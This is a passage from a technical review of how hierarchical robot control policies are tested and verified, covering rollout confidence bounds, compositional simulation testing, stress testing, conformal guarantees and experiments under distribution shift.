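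In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) tested a runtime scheme in a simulated drone race. A learned policy flies the drone inside regions certified by sampling, and a conventional planner steers it back towards a certified region when it leaves them. In 500 simulated starts, the combination overtook the opponent safely more often than the learned policy or the planner alone. The certificates allow an error rate of up to 10%, with 99.9% confidence, and only for states drawn in the same way as the verification samples. Smith and colleagues state that these bounds do not apply to the states the drone meets in flight, and the scheme offers no guarantee outside the certified regions. The planner was active in 38% of steps. The complete calculation took 126 milliseconds on average, but the drone needed a new command every 100 milliseconds, so the scheme was too slow to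 fly a real drone at that rate.

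## Testing in simulation: estimating success rates and searching for failures

Reachability tools and certificates need equations for the robot and its surroundings, and they run slowly or fail on camera images. A simulator can run any sub-policy from any start state, as often as the budget allows. Engineers use these rollouts to estimate how often a sub-policy succeeds and to look for cases where it fails.

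### Confidence bounds from rollouts

Suppose a sub-policy succeeds in $k$ of $n$ independent rollouts. The observed rate $k/n$ may be too high by luck, so a safety argument needs a lower confidence bound. The exact binomial bound is the success rate $p_L$ at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

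If the true rate were below $p_L$, a result at least this good would have probability less than $\alpha$. When no rollout fails, the formula reduces to $p_L=\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100 successes in 100 rollouts and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is 0.970.

Suppose a task needs six sub-policies, and each succeeds in 100 of 100 rollouts. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high can reach 30%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the engineer sets $\alpha=0.05/6$ for each sub-policy. This lowers each bound to 0.953, and their product is only about 0.75. The table shows how many failure-free rollouts this method requires for a joint bound of 0.95.

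| Subtasks | Clean rollouts per sub-policy | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 342 | 1,368 |
| 6 | 561 | 3,366 |
| 10 | 1,033 | 10,330 |
| 20 | 2,337 | 46,740 |

An engineer who needs a bound for only one fixed route can get a much tighter one from the same data. She combines the first rollout of each sub-policy into one imaginary complete run, then the second of each, and so on, to form 100 runs. Each run succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the six success rates. Since all 100 succeeded, that product is at least 0.970 with 95% confidence. With this method, 59 rollouts per sub-policy without a failure are enough for a joint bound of 0.95, however many subtasks there are. The separate bounds are still useful for a library of reusable sub-policies. Because they all hold at once, the engineer can multiply them along any route, including one that nobody considered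 during testing.

Establishing a lower bound of 0.95 on a success rate takes 59 rollouts if none fail and 93 if one fails. In the labyrinth experiments, Neary and colleagues estimated each success rate from 300 rollouts. A sub-policy that succeeded in 297 of them would have an observed rate of 0.99 but a 95% lower bound of 0.974. For five sub-policies with this record, separate lower bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence would multiply to about 0.845. Showing that a sub-policy enters the unsafe set at most once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 rollouts without an accident.

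### Where the rollouts start

Like the corridor's average success rate, these bounds depend on the mix of start states in the test. Suppose a sub-policy succeeds 99% of the time from most of its entry set, but only 50% of the time from one twentieth of it. If the test draws start states evenly, the average success rate is

$$0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.50=0.9655,$$

or about 97%. If the previous sub-policy always finishes in the bad twentieth, the success rate in use is 50%.

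Of 1,000 test rollouts, about 35 fail, and about 25 of those begin in the bad twentieth of start states. An engineer could notice this cluster only if they recorded the start states as well as the number of successes.

She could also divide the entry set into 20 equal cells and test each one separately. If each cell gets 117 rollouts without a failure, or 2,340 in total, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.95 in every cell, at 95% overall confidence. The sub-policy then meets that bound for any mixture of cells, as long as arrivals within each cell are distributed as they were in the test. In this example, the bad cell would fail at once. But the bound may not hold if a predecessor favours one corner of a cell, and extra state variables multiply the number of cells, as they do the number of points in a certificate's grid.

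### Starting from recorded exit states

A more direct remedy is to run the earlier sub-policy first, save the states in which it finishes, and start the next test from those. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues built a testing method on this idea in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (2023). They divide the scenario, meaning the stretch of road and what happens on it, rather than the controllers. Their method would also suit a hierarchical policy whose sub-policies each handle one stretch of road.

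In the first case study by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, one simulated car follows another and must always stay between 5 and 15 metres behind it. The leading car drives up to an intersection and then turns left, goes straight or turns right with equal probability. Both cars steer from camera images. The researchers simulate the approach by itself, record the position and orientation of both cars at the end (the exit state), and draw start states for the three later scenarios from these records. Testing whole runs would require simulating the approach again for every turn. Sampling stops when the standard error of the mean exit state has settled.

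To combine the results, they average over alternatives and multiply along sequences. With uniformly random sampling, the cars met the requirement in all 76 runs of the approach, and in 91%, 90% and 88% of runs for the left, straight and right options. The estimate for the whole drive is therefore

$$1.00\times\tfrac13(0.91+0.90+0.88)\approx0.90.$$

Testing whole drives gave 0.88. That method used 639 long simulations, while the compositional method used 383 short ones. The compositional method needed 3.85 times fewer simulation steps and took a little over two hours instead of six. With Halton sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly, that factor rose to 4.18.

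Part of this saving comes from the stopping rule, which is based on exit states and not on the precision of the success rate. The published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.021 for the compositional estimate and about 0.013 for the whole-drive estimate. Matching the whole-drive precision would take about 2.6 times as many compositional runs, which would reduce the 3.85-fold saving to roughly 1.5-fold. Dividing the runs more evenly would help, because the left turn received 187 and the right turn only 50.

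The estimated success rate of 1.00 for the approach also needs a confidence bound. For 76 runs without a failure, the lower bound is 0.96. The second case study adds obstacles before the approach, and one set of its results is based on only eight runs of the approach, all successful. The lower bound for those is 0.69, but the product still uses 1.00.

The multiplication is exact only if the later tests start from exits of runs that succeeded earlier, in the proportions in which those exits occur. If a car that barely clears an obstacle also tends to arrive at the intersection badly placed, averaging over all exits hides the connection. The 307 later runs reused exits from 76 recorded approaches as their start states, so running more turns would not test an unusual exit state that those 76 approaches never reached.

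For an engineer trying to fix the system, the breakdown of results may be more useful than the speed. In the second case study, the cars met the requirement in only 63% of runs past a wall that blocked half the road, but in 94% of runs past oil barrels. Whole-drive tests gave an overall success rate of 69% and did not show that the wall was the problem.

### Reweighting old rollouts

If a sub-policy already has a large set of test runs, the engineer can reuse them by changing how much each one counts. Let $\iota(s)$ be the density of start states in the test and $o(s)$ the density of states in which the previous sub-policy finishes. The reweighted estimate from $n$ rollouts is

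$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o(s_i)}{\iota(s_i)}\;\mathbf 1[\text{rollout } i\text{ succeeds}].$$

In the earlier example, suppose half of all arrivals now fall in the sub-policy's bad twentieth. Rollouts from there get a weight of 10 and the others a weight of about 0.5, so the expected estimate is $0.5\times0.50+0.5\times0.99=0.745$, which is correct. But the 100 weighted rollouts are only about as informative as 19 fresh ones from the new arrival distribution, because about five of the 100 carry half the total weight. If arrivals fall where the test never started, $\iota(s)$ is zero there and reweighting can't replace the missing rollouts.

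Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, apply this to a neural driving policy in a simulator. They test the policy separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, then predict its behaviour on roads that combine these pieces. They estimate the two densities from samples by placing a small bell curve around each recorded state.

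Their method also handles requirements that depend on the past. One property forbids the car from staying below a certain speed for more than three consecutive steps. A car that is slow for the last two steps of a straight and the first two steps of an intersection breaks this rule, although neither piece breaks it alone. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore carry a small counter across each hand-over, along with the probability of each possible value. The delivery robot's ten-minute limit would need something similar, because time lost in the workshop leaves less for the corridor.

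Pomalapally and colleagues compared predictions with direct tests for seven combined roads and four properties, using 1,000 runs per direct test and 1,000 per piece. The average gap over the 28 pairs of road and property was 0.039. The largest gap was 0.116, for a property about sustained steering, on a road made of a straight followed by the other three pieces in random order. They attribute this gap to poor overlap between the states in which one piece ends and those in which the test of the next piece began.

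On the five fixed sequences, the predictions usually overstated the policy's safety. For the two safety properties, they were higher than the direct measurements in nine of ten cases, by as much as 0.078, a difference several times the sampling error of a direct test with 1,000 runs.

When each of the four pieces had 15 minutes of simulation, the predictions differed by an average of 0.029 from the values the same method gave with its full budget. Direct tests limited to 15 minutes differed by 0.039 from their own full-budget values. When the four pieces shared 15 minutes, the average difference for the predictions rose to 0.038, so their advantage almost disappeared. The method saves time mainly by running the pieces in parallel and reusing the same runs for many roads. These differences measure only how quickly each method converges, and a method can converge to a wrong value.

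*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, 2025) replaces simulation with a probabilistic model of the system and its perception. The method computes a bound on the probability of error for a sequence of scenarios, even if developers do not yet know their order. Its two case studies are an aircraft that steers along taxiways by camera and a small racing car with LiDAR. The analysis takes more computation than statistical simulation, and its bound depends on the accuracy of the model.

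### Searching for failures

A test that samples ordinary conditions spends most of its time on runs that succeed. Falsification instead searches for one run that breaks the requirement, called a counterexample. The search program chooses start states, obstacles and disturbances, runs the simulator, and stops when it finds a counterexample, which an engineer can then replay.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues also used their divided scenarios for falsification. The program tests each scenario in batches of five runs and moves on to the next if it finds no failure. Over ten random seeds, this took less than half as many simulation steps on average as searching whole drives. The later scenarios start from recorded exits, so the program can connect a failure at the intersection to an approach that leads there. A search over the whole entry set can't always do this, because it may find a start state from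 which the corridor sub-policy always crashes but in which the workshop sub-policy never finishes. But a search that uses only recorded exits will miss failures that follow from exits too rare to have been recorded.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues used passive sampling, which ignores the results of earlier runs. A guided search uses those results to choose new conditions to test. For example, it might rank the runs by how close the robot came to a wall, then try conditions similar to those that brought it closest.

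Adaptive stress testing adds a preference for likely failures. The engineer models disturbances such as wheel slip or sensor noise as random variables $x_t$ with known probabilities, and the search looks for

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run entering } U.$$

A tree search or a second reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances. It loses reward for each unlikely disturbance and receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, or a smaller one if the run was a near miss. Suppose wheel slip follows a normal distribution, and the delivery robot goes over the edge of the stairwell after either one slip of four standard deviations or four consecutive slips of 1.5 standard deviations. The penalties for these unlikely slips are $4^2/2=8$ and $4\times1.5^2/2=4.5$, so the series of small slips is about $e^{3.5}\approx33$ times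 as likely. A search for any failure might report the single large slip, which an owner could dismiss as too unlikely to matter.

The program can search a hierarchical policy for failures at different levels. It can disturb one sub-policy at a time, which keeps the runs short, or it can choose the order of sub-policies and leave the physics unchanged. Jothimurugan and colleagues took the second approach when they trained the racing car against an adversary that picks the track segments. Finding failures at a hand-over often requires both, because a disturbance in the workshop causes the failure in the corridor. A program that searches each room separately from well-centred starts will not find them.

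A guided search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than its number of runs suggests. With purely random sampling, the engineer can calculate the chance of missing every failure. If one start state in 10,000 leads to a crash, 10,000 random samples miss all such states 37% of the time. No such formula exists for guided search, because each run depends on the earlier ones and the program may have used all its runs near a harmless close call. Failures found by guided search also don't show how often such failures happen, unless the engineer corrects for the search's bias toward bad cases.

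A search can find only failures that occur under conditions the designer included in the simulation. In the first case study by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, a box in one of nine colours stands near the intersection. Only a black box can confuse the following car's image processing and corrupt its estimate of the distance to the leader. If the designers had left out black, the search would not have found this fault however long it ran. Similarly, testing a robot in a simulator with only dry floors cannot reveal failures caused by wet ones.

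### Retesting after one skill changes

Engineers often retrain one sub-policy and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Rerunning every task that uses that sub-policy can take a lot of resources, so they need to decide which tests to repeat. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) study this decision in simulation. In their main task, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole in four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. They trained four versions of each phase's sub-policy, which differed only in the random seed, and measured what happened when one version replaced another.

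One of the 16 sub-policies, a version of the reach sub-policy, mattered far more than the rest. It succeeded 88% of the time when it controlled the arms by itself for a whole run, while none of the other 15 exceeded 32%. Swapping it into a system that lacked it raised the success rate of the whole task by 46 to 55 percentage points, and swapping it out lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. These gains and losses cancelled out, so replacing the reach sub-policy seemed to have no effect on average. An engineer who looked only at the average over past updates would have concluded that such updates were harmless.

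Qin and colleagues then blended the weights of the best reach network with those of each weaker one, in steps of 10%. Many of the blends failed completely. Across 33 of these blends, the success rate of the sub-policy alone had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate of the whole task. This is better evidence than a comparison of four finished networks, because the experimenters changed the quality of a single sub-policy and left the other phases alone.

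The proposed rule first compares the standalone scores of the old and new versions. If they differ by at least ten points, the engineer keeps the better version without further tests. Otherwise, the engineer retests the whole task. Over 48 updates, this rule matched the reference decision in 81.25% of cases, with half as much testing as retesting the whole task every time. Using the standalone score alone matched the reference decision in 75% of cases, as did always retesting the whole task.

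The full retest matched the reference decision only 75% of the time because it uses a looser criterion. The reference decision rejects any update that does not improve the measured success rate, while the full retest tolerates a drop of up to five points. Its mismatches are therefore ties and small drops that it was designed to accept. The combined rule was right on three more of the 48 decisions than the full retest, which is not enough to show that it catches more dangerous updates.

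The standalone score is also useful for only a few tasks. It worked on the peg task and, in a smaller replication, on opening a door. It could not distinguish between versions on a simple picking task, where they all scored 100%, or on four other tasks, where they all scored zero. The delivery robot's corridor sub-policy would also score zero, because it cannot deliver a parcel from the loading bay by itself. A more suitable test would run each sub-policy on its own subtask, starting from recorded exits.

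Retraining the workshop sub-policy may also change where it finishes, and therefore where the corridor sub-policy starts. A corridor bound that covers the whole entry set still holds, but an average over the old arrivals must be measured again.

Comparing descriptions of two policies cannot replace running them. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained networks independently on two standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, and derived rules from each network's recorded behaviour, each linking a coarse range of states to an action. The rule sets had an average overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the pole-balancing task, different networks' rules almost never conflicted where their conditions matched, with an agreement of 0.999. Yet on fresh states, the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Liu describes this as no better than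 chance and attributes the near-perfect agreement between rules to the coarse grouping of states.

These policies had no hierarchy, and two controllers can disagree without either failing, as when they push a cart in opposite directions at some instant but both keep the pole up. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a comparison of summaries when a sub-policy has been updated. Qin and colleagues similarly found that the distance between two sub-policies' actions on recorded states did not identify the one sub-policy that mattered.

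### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next error with a chosen probability, and it works with any model. Suppose a network predicts how close the robot will come to a wall, and an engineer records how much it overestimated the distance in each of 99 test runs. She uses the 95th smallest error as a safety margin. If the next run comes from the same source as the test runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 5%.

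The argument assumes that the test runs and the next run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This assumption is slightly weaker than independent runs from one distribution, but it still fails if the floor changes between the tests and the next delivery.

A policy that switches between controllers can break the assumption by itself. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) studies a simulated car that must overtake another while a third approaches from the opposite direction. The car's policy is a small hierarchy in which an ordinary controller drives until a learned value function predicts that the controller's next action would lead to danger, and then a learned safe policy takes over. Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to add a margin to the switching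 threshold, based on how much the value function overestimated safety in 10,000 test states.

The margin was meant to correct for the value function's errors, and they expected larger margins to make the car safer. But the number of collisions and road departures did not fall steadily as the margin grew. With the value function that had the largest margin, the car failed in 22% of 50 runs, compared with 2% for the best of the five value functions and 46% for the ordinary controller alone. A likely reason is that the safe policy had trained on states where danger was close, and a large margin made it take over much earlier, in states it had rarely seen.

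Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They freeze the switching rule, run the complete policy from start states drawn from the conditions of use, and count the failures. With $k$ failures in $N$ runs, they use a conformal argument to describe the success probability by a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. The lower 5% point of this distribution is exactly the binomial bound from the start of this section, so the conformal argument requires as many runs as simple counting. For example, two failures in 50 runs give an observed success rate of 0.96 and a lower bound of 0.88.

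It does not relax the conditions either. The second stage covers the shift caused by the new threshold because its runs include that threshold. This stage must be repeated if anyone later adjusts the threshold, retrains a sub-policy or sends the car onto a different road. Using the same 50 runs to choose the best of five policies and then to certify it would also make the result too optimistic.

As with changed dynamics, if the total variation distance between the distributions of runs in testing and in use is at most $\varepsilon$, the success probability falls by at most $\varepsilon$. For the sub-policy with 5% bad arrivals, raising that share to 15% gives $\varepsilon=0.10$, so its success rate, initially 0.9655, must stay above 0.865. The actual rate would be 0.9165. An engineer can estimate $\varepsilon$ for a change in arrivals by recording exit states. Simulated runs alone, however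 many there are, cannot be used to estimate $\varepsilon$ for the gap between a simulator and a real building.

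## Controlled experiments on hierarchical policies in changed environments

A simulator lets an experimenter change one thing and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this with hierarchical policies by changing the dynamics, the order of the subtasks, the states in which sub-policies start, and the positions of objects.

Most of these experiments measure task success and do not count accidents separately. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) observe that research on robustness to distribution shift has mainly measured reward and left safety constraints largely unexplored. Their study measures safety, but its policies are not hierarchical.

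### Longer poles and heavier arms

Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, trained sub-policies to cope with a range of dynamics in two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of vertical for 200 steps. In Acrobot, a motor at the elbow of a hanging two-link arm must swing the arm up to a given height. Training used a half-metre pole in CartPole and a 1-kilogram upper link in Acrobot. The tests used poles up to 5 metres long and upper links up to 5.5 kilograms, with 100 episodes at each setting.

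Before training, the researchers drew five pole lengths of 0.5 to 5 metres and five masses of 1 to 5 kilograms, and used them to make five versions of the equations of motion. The simulator kept the original pole and arm, but whenever the algorithm updated its value estimates, it predicted the next state with all five versions and used the state with the lowest value. This applies the worst-case rule of a robust Markov decision process during training, but it does not prove a lower bound on how often the trained network will succeed.

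A single network had trouble learning both tasks at once. When Mankowitz and colleagues gave it two copies of its last hidden layer, one for each task, it learned both. These options did well on the original pole and arm but worse as the dynamics changed, especially in CartPole. Options trained with the worst-case rule solved both tasks across the tested range of dynamics.

The tests hardly went beyond the range that the designers had allowed for in training, so they show robustness to an anticipated shift. The hierarchy was also very simple. The task determined which option ran for the whole episode, so the policy never had to switch between options or make a high-level choice. In terms of safety, a low CartPole score means that the pole fell early, but the Acrobot score measures only how quickly the arm reaches its target height.

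In a second CartPole experiment, each option could only push left or right with fixed probabilities, whatever the state. A learned boundary based on the pole's angle and angular speed determined which option ran. After training, one option always pushed right and the other always pushed left, so balancing the pole depended entirely on choosing between them. Surprisingly, this policy balanced every longer pole in the test, although it had trained only on the half-metre pole and without the worst-case rule.

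Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to the coarse boundary. A longer pole moves to a slightly different state after each push, but usually stays on the same side of the boundary, so the same option remains active. The direction of the shift may also have helped, because the tests included no pole shorter than half a metre, and longer poles topple more slowly.

According to *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019), training for the worst case produces options that are too cautious in average conditions. The paper instead uses the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. Suppose a cautious workshop sub-policy takes 60 seconds on any floor, while a brisk one takes 30 seconds on a dry floor, 45 on a waxed floor and 90 on an oily one. Suppose also that these floors occur 90%, 9% and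 1% of the time. Worst-case training would select the cautious sub-policy. Training on the worst 10% of cases would select the brisk one, which averages 49.5 seconds over those cases.

That seems sensible for delays, but if an oily floor caused a fall down the stairs, the owner might still want the worst-case rule. The newer method also requires the probability of each kind of floor, which a distribution shift can change.

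### Safety constraints on unseen patients

Safe reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximise its expected return while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, such as time spent in a dangerous state, below a limit. Both expectations depend on the training environment.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies trained with eight safe learning algorithms remain safe for new patients. In their simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in insulin sensitivity, absorption and clearance, so the dynamics change with each new patient, but the policy observes none of these traits. The study covers 72 settings, which combine the eight algorithms with three pairings of diabetes type and therapy and three age groups. Policies that kept the training patients' blood glucose in a healthy range often violated the safety requirements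 on unseen patients. This happened across diabetes types, age groups and families of algorithms.

They then added a shield, a program that checks recommendations before the patient receives them. It takes the policy's most likely doses, combines each with every possible meal size and predicts the resulting glucose levels with a learned model. The model adapts to each patient by finding the mixture of its components that best fits that patient's data. If predicted glucose leaves the safe range, the shield makes that recommendation much less likely. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, it blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates. With the shield, the time patients spent in the healthy range rose by 13–14% for two strong algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO. A clinical risk index and glucose variability fell.

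The shield does not guarantee safety, because it lowers the probability of a risky recommendation without making it zero, and its predictions can be wrong. Kwon and colleagues turn off the predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Part of that range is below the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL, so a patient whose glucose is already low may have only the original policy for protection.

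Each of these policies chooses its recommendations directly, and the shield filters those recommendations without choosing among sub-policies, so the policies are not hierarchical. The finding still matters for hierarchies because engineers can train sub-policies with the same algorithms.

### New orders of familiar subtasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues keep the dynamics fixed and change only the order of the subtasks. They describe training as a game between two players with opposite goals. The first player consists of the sub-policies, which drive the car to the end of the current segment. The adversary then chooses the next segment so as to minimise the car's total reward. If the car has reached state $s$ in the exit set of subtask $\sigma$, the value of that state is the value of its worst continuation:

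$$V(s,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma'}V(s',\sigma').$$

Here $s'$ is the same physical state in the coordinates of the next segment. Suppose finishing close to one wall is worth 10 if a straight follows and 2 if a turn follows, while finishing in the centre is worth 6 before a straight and 5 before a turn. Training on the average would favour the wall, which averages 6 against 5.5 for the centre. The game favours the centre because its worst case is 5, against 2 for the wall. Each sub-policy therefore learns to finish in a state that suits every possible successor, whereas Ivanov and colleagues wrote that preference into the reward by hand.

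The adversary is at least as strong as any fixed track, because it chooses each segment after the car has finished the previous one. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the sub-policies' expected reward on the worst track is at least as high as their expected reward against this adversary. They also prove that their method converges to the best solution when there are finitely many states and actions. Neither result gives a probability of avoiding a wall, and the convergence proof does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

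The first experiment uses a simulated robot in a room with internal walls and three exits. Each exit leads to an identical room, and a task is a sequence of up to five exits. The second uses the racing car on tracks of up to 25 segments. The networks take 1,081 LiDAR distances as input, and the controller receives a signal from the simulation when a segment ends. Jothimurugan and colleagues repeated training ten times for the rooms and five times for the car. They tested the sub-policies on random sequences and on sequences from a tree search for subtasks that the sub-policies could not complete in time.

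They trained two versions of their method, one of which trains the sub-policies in parallel. Both completed more subtasks than four baselines, although the parallel version did worse than the other. The most informative baseline trained its sub-policies on the states in which other sub-policies had actually finished, but did not train them to finish in states from which the next sub-policy could succeed. It could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, for example, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, from which the right-hand exit of the next room was hard to reach. Training sub-policies on the states they will actually start from is therefore not enough if some of those states are bad starting points.

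The experiments measure only completion, so a crash counts the same as running out of time. Random and adversarial test sequences gave similar results, probably because a random choice among three or five subtasks often produces a difficult one. In the rooms, random sequences also worked for training but needed more data. Sub-policies with hundreds of possible successors would better test whether the adversary is necessary.

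More recent work leaves the sub-policies unchanged and improves the search for a workable order in which to run them. *Reconfiguring Procedural Knowledge for Compositional Robot Skill Adaptation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents RecPo, a system that stores the start state, end state and duration of past skill executions. It arranges these records in several graphs, each representing one aspect of the scene. For a new task, RecPo takes a few states from a demonstration and searches the graphs for a sequence of skills that would produce the same changes. On long simulated kitchen tasks that were not among its records, it scored 91.9% on a measure of completing subtasks in the right order, higher than retrieval and skill-chaining methods. This again measures task success. Because the records describe what the skills did in the past, they may mislead the search after the dynamics change.

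### Starting where the previous skill stopped

In their 2021 skill-chaining experiments, Lee and colleagues examined the shift that one sub-policy causes for the next, with no other change in the environment. A simulated robot arm assembles a table by attaching four legs, or a chair by attaching four sets of parts. Each task has four sub-policies in a fixed order. The furniture starts within 2 centimetres and 3 degrees of its usual position.

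The four sub-policies first train separately, using a task reward and 200 demonstrations for each part. Lee and colleagues then add a term to the reward of sub-policy $i$:

$$R_i=\lambda_1R_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda_3\,\mathbf 1[s'\in\beta_i]\,D_{i+1}(s').$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the set of states in which sub-policy $i$ finishes successfully. $D_{i+1}$ is a classifier trained to give high scores to states from which the next sub-policy has succeeded and low scores to states in which sub-policy $i$ currently finishes. The extra term therefore rewards sub-policy $i$ for finishing in states similar to those from which the next sub-policy has succeeded. In this method, called terminal-state regularisation, training alternates between the sub-policies and the classifiers.

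The comparison method, policy sequencing, trains each sub-policy to start from its predecessor's final states but does not restrict the states in which that sub-policy finishes. The table shows the average share of the assembly that each method completed, from 200 test episodes for five random seeds.

| Method | Structure | Table | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | One policy | 0.09 | 0.14 |
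| Reinforcement and imitation learning | One policy | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SPiRL, which learns skills of fixed length from data | Hierarchy | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Policy sequencing | Four sub-policies | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-state regularisation | Four sub-policies | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The share of runs that completed the whole assembly rose from 59% to 87% for the table and from 0% to 56% for the chair. The improvement is large, although the 0% does not quite fit the table above, because an average of 0.77 is possible only if at least 8% of runs attached all four parts. With regularisation, most failures on the chair must have happened at the last part, since 56% complete runs and 44% that stopped after three parts would give an average of exactly 0.89.

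Lee and colleagues also recorded 300 final states of the third chair sub-policy at several points in training. Without regularisation, these states spread out as the sub-policy learned to handle more starts, which supports the explanation that the next sub-policy then faced too wide a range of starts. With regularisation, the final states became more concentrated.

The arm returned to its starting pose after each part, so most of the remaining mismatch was in the position of the furniture. The experiment did not test stiffer screws or heavier parts. Sub-policies trained to finish in a small set of states might handle such changes worse than those trained on a wide range of states, because they have practised from fewer starting states.

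### Moved objects and new combinations of skills

*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these shifts in one system. The high-level policy is a language model that chooses each skill and decides when to stop it. The sub-policies learn from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Each skill has four versions, based on different assumptions about what the movement depends on. For instance, one version of a grasp might depend only on the gripper's position relative to the object.

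Jiang and colleagues first tested such assumptions on six single-skill tasks. After 20 demonstrations, all the methods succeeded in every test within the familiar range of positions. Beyond that range, a plain policy succeeded 25% of the time, a policy with one fixed assumption 36%, and the policies with assumptions chosen by a language model 88%. Tests in familiar conditions therefore could not distinguish the fragile policies from the robust ones. The policies that reached 88% did have an advantage, because the researchers selected them by their success in separate trials with the same kinds of shift.

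The main experiment has five longer tasks in simulation, such as swapping two blocks or inserting a peg, with 12 demonstrations of each. It contains three sets of tests:

- **Moved objects.** Objects start 13 to 27.5 millimetres from their usual positions, outside the demonstrated range.
- **Resumed or shortened tasks.** The robot continues a half-finished task or stops early at a requested point.
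- **New compositions.** The robot has to skip or reorder skills, or start one from a situation that never preceded it in a demonstration.

Each test case had one run. The numbers of successes were as follows.

| System | Moved objects (of 40) | Resumed or shortened (of 40) | New compositions (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20 | 37 | 8 |
| No verification, three versions per skill | 21 | 27 | 7 |
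| Verification scores but no skill descriptions | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Skill names only | 8 | 26 | 2 |
| Fixed order of skills, no language model | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Language model with one network for all skills | 13 | 28 | 6 |
| One plain policy for the whole task | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| One policy with a chosen assumption | 4 | not tested | not tested |

Eight of the 16 new compositions succeeded, which shows that recombination is possible, but a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 25% to 75%. In one success, the robot returned a full container without pouring it. The description of the return skill mentioned an empty container, but it also showed that the skill did not depend on the contents, and the language model inferred that it would work on a full one. All three compositions with the peg failed. In them, the peg-retrieval skill had to start either with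 the arm in its home position and the box already open or with the peg lying on the table, and the demonstrations contained neither situation.

Other failures occurred when the robot dropped an object or accidentally pushed a drawer shut. The demonstrations included no recoveries from such mistakes, so the system had no skill for recovering from them.

Jiang and colleagues chose the distances for the moved objects after seeing results on a harder set of layouts, in which the objects lay twice as far outside the demonstrated range. The 50% success rate was therefore measured under a fairly mild shift. They also counted a run as successful as soon as the goal condition first held. In one case, they credited the system without verification with storing a block that was still falling at about 1.7 metres per second. A success rate measured this way is weak evidence of whether the robot leaves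 the scene in a safe state.

### A verification score that misled the high-level policy

In one of the five tasks, the robot must open a box, take out a peg, turn it and insert it in a hole. When the pegs were moved, the system solved all eight layouts without verification but only one with it. Verification seemed to help on the other four tasks, where the system solved 19 of 32 layouts with it and 13 without it.

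The problem arose in the skill that turns the peg and holds it ready for insertion. To verify each version, Jiang and colleagues started it from the 12 states where the skill began in the demonstrations, ran it for 1.5 times as long as the demonstrated movement, and checked the peg's position at the end. The second version passed 8 of 12 checks and the third passed none. The verification report recommended the second version as the default and advised against the third.

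But the third version had brought the peg into position in all 12 runs, after 17 to 19 seconds. It then kept moving and lost the position before the check at 28.5 seconds. In use, the language model sets stopping conditions that the program checks after every step, so it could have stopped the third version at the right moment and started the insertion. The language model tried the third version first in four of the eight layouts when it didn't have the scores, but always started with the second version when it did.

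The verification kept the option's policy but replaced its termination condition with a fixed time limit, so in Sutton and colleagues' terms it tested a different option, which scored 0 out of 12. If the test had stopped each run when it reached the exit set, as Neary and colleagues assume, all 12 runs would have met the exit condition.

A second weakness was that the scores came only from demonstrated start states, while the tests used moved pegs, so the ranking need not hold in the tests. The experiment does not show how much each weakness contributed. The full system also had a fourth version of each skill, so the scores were not the only difference. Even so, seven layouts changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, and the third version's records show why its score was wrong.

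An engineer can avoid this error by testing each sub-policy with the stopping rule it will use in deployment, starting from the states its predecessors produce. Otherwise, a low score may be as misleading as a high one. In this case, the low score led the high-level policy to avoid a useful skill rather than rely too much on a bad one.

### Hierarchical and flat policies compared

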